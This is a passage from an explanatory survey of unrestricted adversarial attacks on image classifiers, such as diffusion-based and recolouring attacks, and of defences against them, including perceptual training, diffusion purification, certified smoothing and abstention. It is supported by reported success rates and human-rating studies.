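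The code is very sensitive, and careless adjustments can change what the picture shows. Jiang and colleagues therefore first train a small add-on that helps the diffusion model reproduce the original photograph, and then search for an error. They repeated the experiment with four different substitutes and tested the resulting images on networks that the attack had not used. On average, these networks misclassified between 75% and 88% of the images.

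The attack also succeeded against defended systems, with an average success rate of 70.2% across twelve of them. The rate was 71.2% against DiffPure, which tries to clean an image with a diffusion model before classifying it.

One of the twelve systems in this average, a recent adversarially trained transformer, is an important exception. The attack succeeded against it 42.1% of the time, compared with 38.9% for SemanticAdv, the simple shift of hue and saturation. An older diffusion attack called ACA did best, at 51.1%. Training on small changes therefore seems to reduce the advantage of the more elaborate method, but the error rate remains high.

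*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restricts the adjustments to broad patterns in the code, because different networks are more likely to rely on the same broad patterns than on the same fine detail. Its average success rate on ordinary networks ranged from 43% to 65%, depending on the substitute. Against four adversarially trained networks, it was 62.8%, but these are all older Inception designs, so the result is weak evidence about the best current defences. On the substitute itself, the success rate was 96.4%, and cleaning the images with four purification methods lowered it by only about 6 percentage points on average.

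*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) generates a new picture from random noise instead of altering a photograph, though the attacker can supply a photograph as a guide. At each step, the diffusion model makes the picture look more like its true class while the attack steers the classifier towards a chosen wrong label. The attack succeeded 97.6% of the time with full access to a ResNet-50, and the resulting pictures fooled other networks 51.2% of the time on average. Because the method generates new pictures, an attacker could use it for spam but not for pirating a particular broadcast.

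These success rates are hard to compare across papers, so a difference of a few points means little. Pan's and Huang's groups both tested an earlier method, DiffAttack, by making images with a ResNet-50 and trying them on another network, VGG-19. Pan and colleagues report a success rate of 75.6%, and Huang and Tang report 51.2%.

### Do people still see the same thing?

These success rates count as real errors only if people still see the original class, and a generator may have changed it.

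*SCOOTER* gives a formal definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. It starts with an image x that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier f gets right. The attacker makes a new image x′ by a change that no ℓp distance limits. The result counts if it meets three conditions:

1. The label that people most often give to x′ is the same as the one they most often give to x.
2. The classifier gives x′ a different label.
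3. People rate the altered images, on average, as about as genuine as unaltered ones. The two averages may differ by at most a tolerance Δ.

The third condition suits an attacker who has to avoid suspicion, but it is stricter than a pirate needs.

Fazlija and colleagues tested the third condition for six attacks. They invited 599 people through an online platform and kept the ratings of 346 after screening for colour vision, understanding of the task and attention. Each participant rated 50 unaltered and 50 altered photographs on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants never compared an altered image side by side with its original.

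The researchers set the tolerance at 0.2, based on how much the average rating of real photographs varied between samples of participants. They used an equivalence test, which assumes that the gap is too large unless the ratings show otherwise.

In the table, the first three attacks change colours and the other three use diffusion models. The success rates are for the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

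| Attack | Success rate | Average rating of altered images | Gap from real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 1.87 |

None of the six attacks passed, and even the smallest gap was more than five times the tolerance. The most convincing attack fooled the network least often, and the least convincing one fooled it most often. A seventh attack, designed to work on many networks, also failed, with a gap of about 1.0 and a success rate of 3.6%.

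Participants knew they were looking for edited pictures, so ordinary viewers would probably notice less. The attacks may also have needed larger changes because the chosen network was robust. Still, the results contradict the common claim that these attacks are imperceptible.

The panel did not test the first condition, because nobody asked the participants what the pictures showed. It is therefore unknown how many of the 6,924 successful images kept their class. Most of the NCF images probably did, since recolouring leaves shapes in place. The doubt is greatest for ACA, because Fazlija and colleagues describe its outputs as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with an abstract version of the main object.

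Other networks also misclassified ACA's images most often. Four ordinary networks classified about 99% of the original photographs correctly, but only 27% to 36% of ACA's versions. Some of these apparent mistakes may be reasonable because the altered picture no longer shows the original object.

### Papers that skip the human check

Fazlija and colleagues found that many attack papers include no human evaluation of the images. The SemanticAdv paper didn't evaluate image quality at all, and the DiffAttack and ACA papers relied on automated scores. The cAdv and AdvPP papers used human raters, but Fazlija and colleagues consider these studies too weak to show that the changes are imperceptible.

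Newer papers also rely on automated scores. Jiang and colleagues compare image quality using several scores, including LPIPS, and by visually inspecting examples themselves. Pan and colleagues use LPIPS and FID, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images.

*SCOOTER* shows that such scores can mislead. A metric closely related to FID ranked NCF as the most realistic of the six attacks, although people found it the least realistic. *SCOOTER* also compared 15 measures, including LPIPS, with people's ratings of individual images, and none correlated reliably with the ratings across all six attacks. Even the best measure rarely had a correlation above 0.3.

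In the CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, about 28% of the attacked images that fooled the best network no longer fitted their labels, even though the changes were small. If the same share applied to Jiang and colleagues' best result, the success rate would fall from 88% to about 63%. This is a rough estimate, and the real correction could be larger or smaller because the images and attacks are so different.

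Jiang's results suggest that the attack succeeds less often when its pictures stay closer to the originals. A variant that adjusts the text prompt instead of the image code produced pictures much closer to the originals by LPIPS (0.09 compared with 0.23), but its average success rate was 62% instead of 88%.

### Models trained on images and text

Models trained on captioned images did fairly well on fixed changes. In Zimmerli and colleagues' tests, two large versions of SigLIP, which matches images to text, did almost as well as DINOv2-G. Most CLIP models did worse than expected given the size of their training sets, and the researchers suspect the cause is poorly matched captions from the web.

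The study also included PaliGemma, a model that can answer questions about pictures, but the researchers used only its internal image features and trained a new classification layer on them. The test therefore doesn't show how well PaliGemma would answer a question about a masked photograph.

Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same task as their human panel to see whether it could replace the panel as a cheap first check. It rated 96% of the real photographs as real and recognized 89% to 95% of the images from four attacks as altered. It did worse on the two attacks that people found most convincing, recognizing 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's. People rated AdvPP's images as modified on average, while GPT-4o rated most of them as real.

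These results don't show whether GPT-4o, or the stronger models that have since replaced it, would make the same mistakes as the classifiers, because detecting an edit is a different skill from naming an object. GPT-4o could miss every sign of editing in a picture of a lizard and still identify the lizard.

### How large the gaps are

The gap between people and networks has narrowed most for fixed changes. The best network now fails on about one image in ten across a wide range of masks, corruptions and styles. The strongest evidence that a large gap remains comes from recolouring, where a search for new colours fooled an adversarially trained network on 92% of images. The colours looked wrong to people, but that would not deter someone trying to get a pirated or banned picture past a classifier.

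The size of the gap is uncertain for diffusion attacks because their high success rates include both real errors and images that may have changed class. Researchers could separate the two by asking people to name the object in each image as well as rate the image's realism. A *SCOOTER* study costs about £215 per attack, and its altered images are already public.

Viewpoint remains the least tested of these changes. None of the diffusion attacks described here searches for a camera angle that causes misclassification, although a real attacker could find one by walking around the object with a phone.

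## Can a classifier be defended against changes that no distance bounds?

Adversarial training needs a set of allowed changes to search. An ℓp ball is one such set, but no size of ball matches the set of changes that preserve content. To protect against recolouring, overlays or new camera angles, a defender has to describe the allowed changes another way or find a defence that doesn't need such a description.

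### Training against a learned distance

Oracle-aligned training uses the perceptual distance LPIPS as a penalty. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used it as the limit itself. If φ(x) is the list of a network's internal responses to an image x, suitably rescaled, the distance between two images is

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

Perceptual adversarial training works like ordinary adversarial training, except that the attacker may use any image with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. This makes the search for an attack harder, because there is no simple way to move an image back inside an LPIPS ball. The attack therefore maximizes the loss minus a penalty, λ × max(0, d − ε), and adjusts λ until the resulting image is within the limit.

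To check LPIPS distance against human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people about 2,800 pairs of images, one image after the other for a second each, and asked whether the two were the same. The average LPIPS distance for each type and strength of attack had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers.

The table shows accuracy on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. "All five" is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every one of the ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG, bending and recolouring attacks. The perceptually trained network was not trained on any of these attacks.

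| Training | Ordinary images | Bending | Recolouring | All five | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ changes | 81.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 changes | 75.3% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Recolouring | 90.1% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

On CIFAR-10, one version of perceptual training reached 27.8% accuracy against four attacks combined. The best network trained directly on all four attacks reached 21.4%, although it was more accurate on ordinary images (84.0% compared with 71.6%).

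In the last column, the perceptual attack left the perceptually trained network with an accuracy of 2.4%, so its resistance to five familiar attacks didn't extend to the whole LPIPS ball. Laidlaw and colleagues aimed to defend only against changes that people don't notice, and explicitly excluded visible patches. A pirate would need a much larger ball, which would again include images from other classes.

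The LPIPS distance is also a neural network, and attackers can fool it. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) changed photographs by at most 0.05 per pixel value, which is hard to see. For nearly every photograph, this pushed the distance above 0.5, the level at which they expect people to notice a difference. A defender who trains within an LPIPS limit can therefore miss changes that are almost invisible.

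They responded by training the distance adversarially too, which helped only partly. One test measures how well a distance matches people's judgments of which of two distorted pictures is closer to the original. On one group of distortions, an attack lowered the score of LPIPS from 83.5% to 70.0%, and that of the adversarially trained distance from 83.0% to 75.2%.

Ghazanfari and colleagues then attacked Laidlaw's two CIFAR-10 networks within a hardened distance of 0.5, and accuracy fell to 0.0% and 0.2%. Some of this drop may come from a looser limit, because small changes have lower values under the hardened distance than under LPIPS.

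The *SCOOTER* study showed that learned distances were still unreliable in 2025. An ideal distance would amount to a perfect classifier, so a defender can only hope for a good approximation.

### Letting a generator define the changes

In 2020, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter proposed learning the allowed changes from examples, such as photographs of the same room under different lights. A generator g takes an image x and a short list of numbers c, and produces an altered version. The allowed set is then

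{ g(x, c) : ‖c‖ ≤ r }.

The limit r applies to the code c, not the pixels, so a lighting change can be small in c even if it alters every pixel. Adversarial training searches over c for the most harmful version of the image. Wong and Kolter used this method to make networks more robust to lighting changes and common corruptions.

A generator can only produce the kinds of change it has learned, so one trained on pairs of photographs taken under different lighting cannot produce stickers or borders. A poor generator also helps less, as Stutz and colleagues found with images of clothing. But a defender who already knows the threat can collect the right examples. For instance, a broadcaster could pair original footage with pirated copies.

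Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, made adversarial images without starting from an existing image. They trained a generator to draw pictures of a requested class, then searched for input codes that made it draw pictures a separate classifier got wrong. People confirmed that the pictures belonged to the requested class.

This was an attack, but a defender could add such pictures to the training data. Their labels come from the request used to generate them, however, and may not match what the pictures show. Diffusion models now generate far more varied images, but some recent attacks built on them produce images that only vaguely resemble the original object. Training on those images with the original label would teach a classifier to make invariance errors, so a person still needs to check them.

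### Cleaning the image before classifying it

Purification tries to remove the attack from the image without changing the classifier. The defender doesn't have to predict the type of attack or retrain anything, which makes the method attractive against unfamiliar changes.

The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built from an ordinary diffusion model. It has two steps:

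1. Mix the image x with Gaussian noise z to get √α × x + √(1 − α) × z, where α is a number between 0 and 1. A lower α means more noise.
2. Run the diffusion model to remove the noise, and classify the result.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding more noise to both attacked and ordinary images never moves their distributions farther apart, by a standard statistical measure. But the noise also hides the content, so the defender has to choose a moderate amount.

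A moderate amount of noise doesn't erase even a small attack. Suppose α is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for diffusion models. An attack that shifts every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 of the full range has an ℓ2 length of about 3.5 on this scale, and 3.3 after the mixing. The noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of only 0.32. A detector given the exact pattern could still find it easily, so the defence depends on the diffusion model treating the pattern as noise.

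In its first tests, DiffPure beat adversarial training by up to 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 points on ImageNet under AutoAttack, and by up to 36 points against attacks that the other defences had not trained on. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the original CIFAR-10 score as 70.64% and notes that later tests showed such gains were overestimated.

### How stronger tests changed the picture

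Attacking DiffPure takes a lot of computation because a gradient has to pass through dozens of denoising steps, and the noise differs on every run. Many tests of purifiers therefore used BPDA, a shortcut that computes gradients as if the purifier returned the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this shortcut works poorly on diffusion purifiers because they noticeably alter even images that nobody has attacked.

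Nie and colleagues could compute the full gradient, but Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether the usual attacks were the strongest against this type of defence. An attack described in *ADBM* (2024), which computes the full gradient and averages over many noise samples, reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to about 41% to 46%.

More recent tests gave lower figures. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a weaker purifier with nine denoising steps had a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% after 100 attack steps. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for standard diffusion purification on CIFAR-10 under DiffBreak, a test that Kassis, Hengartner and Yu published in 2025.

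Randomness accounts for much of the disagreement. Suppose a classifier labels a purified image correctly nine times out of ten, depending on the noise. A test that runs each image once would usually record a correct label, but an attacker who can submit the same image 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one wrong label.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) separates the effect of randomness from the effect of cleaning by giving the attacker the random draws in advance. The results suggest that purifiers mostly make it hard to find a good direction of attack and do little to remove the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities* supports this by mapping how purifiers respond to small changes. They often smoothed or redirected a change, but less often restored the response to the clean image.

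Defenders have responded by training the diffusion model on attacked images, so that it learns to remove the attacks. *TARO*'s purifier was also more robust than the standard method under the DiffBreak test. Purification may therefore still be useful, although the early claim that an off-the-shelf diffusion model outperforms adversarial training has not held up.

### Edits that already look natural

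Better training wouldn't solve the problem of large natural edits. Nie and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the distance from the purified image to the clean one is at most

‖edit‖ + (two terms that grow with the amount of noise).

This is only an upper limit, but it grows with the size of the edit and never guarantees that purification will bring the image closer to the original.

A denoiser moves an image towards a plausible one, but a darker photograph or one with a wide border is already plausible. *TARO* notes that changes close to the statistics of natural images are hard for denoisers to remove. The defender could add enough noise to hide the border, but that much noise would also hide real objects of a similar size.

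This may help explain why purification did so little against the diffusion attacks by Jiang's and Pan's groups.

### Using the generator as the classifier

A diffusion model can also choose the label directly. A diffusion classifier adds noise z to the image and has the model predict that noise once for each class, on the assumption that the image shows that class. It picks the class y with the smallest average error,

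average of ‖z − ẑ(noisy image, y)‖²,

where ẑ is the model's prediction. The hope is that a model that can draw a whole dog will not mistake one for a cat because of a faint pattern. But the method is slow. With 1,000 classes and 100 noise samples, it would need 100,000 predictions per picture.

Experience with digits gives another reason for caution, since ABS, which also relies on generative models, made more invariance errors than an undefended network.

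As an alternative that takes less computation, Yagoda and colleagues built classifiers on a diffusion model's internal features. On ImageNet, one version was 74.3% accurate on ordinary images and 39.0% accurate under a ten-step attack, the kind that proved too weak on CIFAR-10. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not match the best adversarially trained networks.

### Keeping some changes out of training

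Defences often do well on the changes used to train them. In Laidlaw's experiments, the network trained on recolouring was 69.3% accurate under that attack and at most 0.2% under every other attack. Gilmer and colleagues proposed testing on families of changes kept out of training, which would reveal such gaps.

They also had a practical reason. Measuring accuracy on a fixed set of unfamiliar changes is easier to do correctly than searching for the worst possible change. By 2018, later attacks had broken at least 18 defences that had at first appeared successful.

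Researchers have partly adopted the proposal, notably in the ImageNet-UA benchmark. Laidlaw and colleagues also report average accuracy on attacks left out of training, which was 46.4% for their best ImageNet network and 31.5% for one trained on ℓ2 changes. But the best-known scores are still for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets.

The proposal has two weaknesses. Once a benchmark is public, designers can tune their defences to it, so the withheld changes are no longer unfamiliar. An attacker can also invent a change that nobody collected, or search a family of changes for the worst one. Gilmer and colleagues concede that the test is not a complete solution, but they argue that passing it is a necessary step, because a classifier that fails under simple random changes will certainly fail against a skilled attacker.

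### Proofs for brightness and rotation

For a few simple changes, a defender can prove that no version of the change causes an error. The proof adapts randomized smoothing by randomizing the change instead of the pixels.

Take brightness. Adding b to every pixel value and then adding b′ has the same effect as adding b + b′, provided that no value goes past black or white. A classifier can therefore take a majority vote over copies with random brightness shifts, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a share p of the copies get the winning label, the vote can't change for any shift smaller than

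σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, the guarantee covers shifts of up to 0.47. For a 224 by 224 colour image, a shift of 0.4 is an ℓ2 change of about 155, which is more than the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. By comparison, smoothing with pixel noise gives guarantees for ℓ2 distances of around 0.5.

Rotation is harder because turning a picture by 10° twice doesn't give exactly the same pixels as turning it once by 20°. The computer has to estimate new pixel values each time, and the proof must also bound the resulting error. In 2021, Linyi Li and colleagues published TSS, a method that bounds this error. It guaranteed correct labels on 30.4% of ImageNet test images for every rotation of up to 30° in either direction.

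These guarantees cover large but specific changes. All the brightness shifts of a photograph form a single line through a space of 150,528 dimensions. A guarantee for brightness shifts doesn't cover an attacker who also draws a line across the picture. Defenders can prove results for combinations of changes, but each added change enlarges the set that the proof has to cover. The 2025 improvements in smoothing with diffusion models concern ℓ2 changes, so they don't extend these guarantees to other visible edits.

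### Allowing the classifier to abstain

A classifier that may answer "I don't know" has an easier task, because it doesn't have to recognize every strange image. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a public contest for such classifiers. The defender's program receives an image and answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers can see all its code and submit any image.

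An attack succeeds if the program names one of the two objects and every human judge agrees that the image plainly shows the other. The contest needs no distance measure because people judge each image.

A program may abstain on any attacked image, but the rules require it to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly, so it cannot abstain on everything. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

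Before the main contest, the organizers held a warm-up with fixed attacks. The table gives each program's accuracy when it could abstain on a fifth of the images.

| Defence | Rotation and shift | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 (January 2019) | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato (December 2019) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures come from the project's page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*. In April 2020, the organizers were checking the winning entry and preparing to open the main contest. The page still describes that contest as upcoming, and the code was last changed in September 2020, according to a copy indexed by Ecosyste.ms in 2024.

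The warm-up therefore shows that a defence can withstand known attacks on an easy task. Brown and colleagues had warned that many entries would be tailored to the fixed attacks and fail against others. The main contest was supposed to test whether defences withstand those other attacks, but there is no sign that any defence has faced its 90-day trial.

Abstention also causes problems outside a contest. A site that receives a million pictures a day and abstains on 20% of them must handle 200,000 some other way, and attackers can deliberately increase that number. Brown and colleagues have in mind uses where abstaining does little harm. For example, a home assistant that can't determine whom to message can prompt its owner for the name.

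### Protection outside the classifier

Some defences add sensors instead of improving the image classifier. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of the iPhone's face unlock, which uses a depth map and a heat map as well as an ordinary picture, so a thief needs more than a convincing photograph. A depth sensor might also have stopped the Discord user with the video game character. Extra sensors make attacks harder but not impossible, and hackers had demonstrated a way past the iPhone system by 2018.

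Sensors help only when the defender controls the camera. A social media site receives finished files, so it has to rely on other measures, such as banning accounts after the filter blocks an upload and letting users report pictures the filter missed. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that such policies could make even a weak classifier good enough to use.

Human reviewers can recognize a banned picture under changes that fool a network, but they are slow and expensive. The delay matters most for live broadcasts, because a pirated boxing match has lost most of its value by the time someone reviews it the next day. Many people may also see an intimate picture before anyone reports it.

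Software could select images for human review, for example by looking for signs of editing. In the *SCOOTER* tests, GPT-4o missed most of the images from the most convincing attack, though newer models may do better. Even a perfect detector of edits would flag many harmless images, because people routinely crop, filter and decorate photos before posting them.
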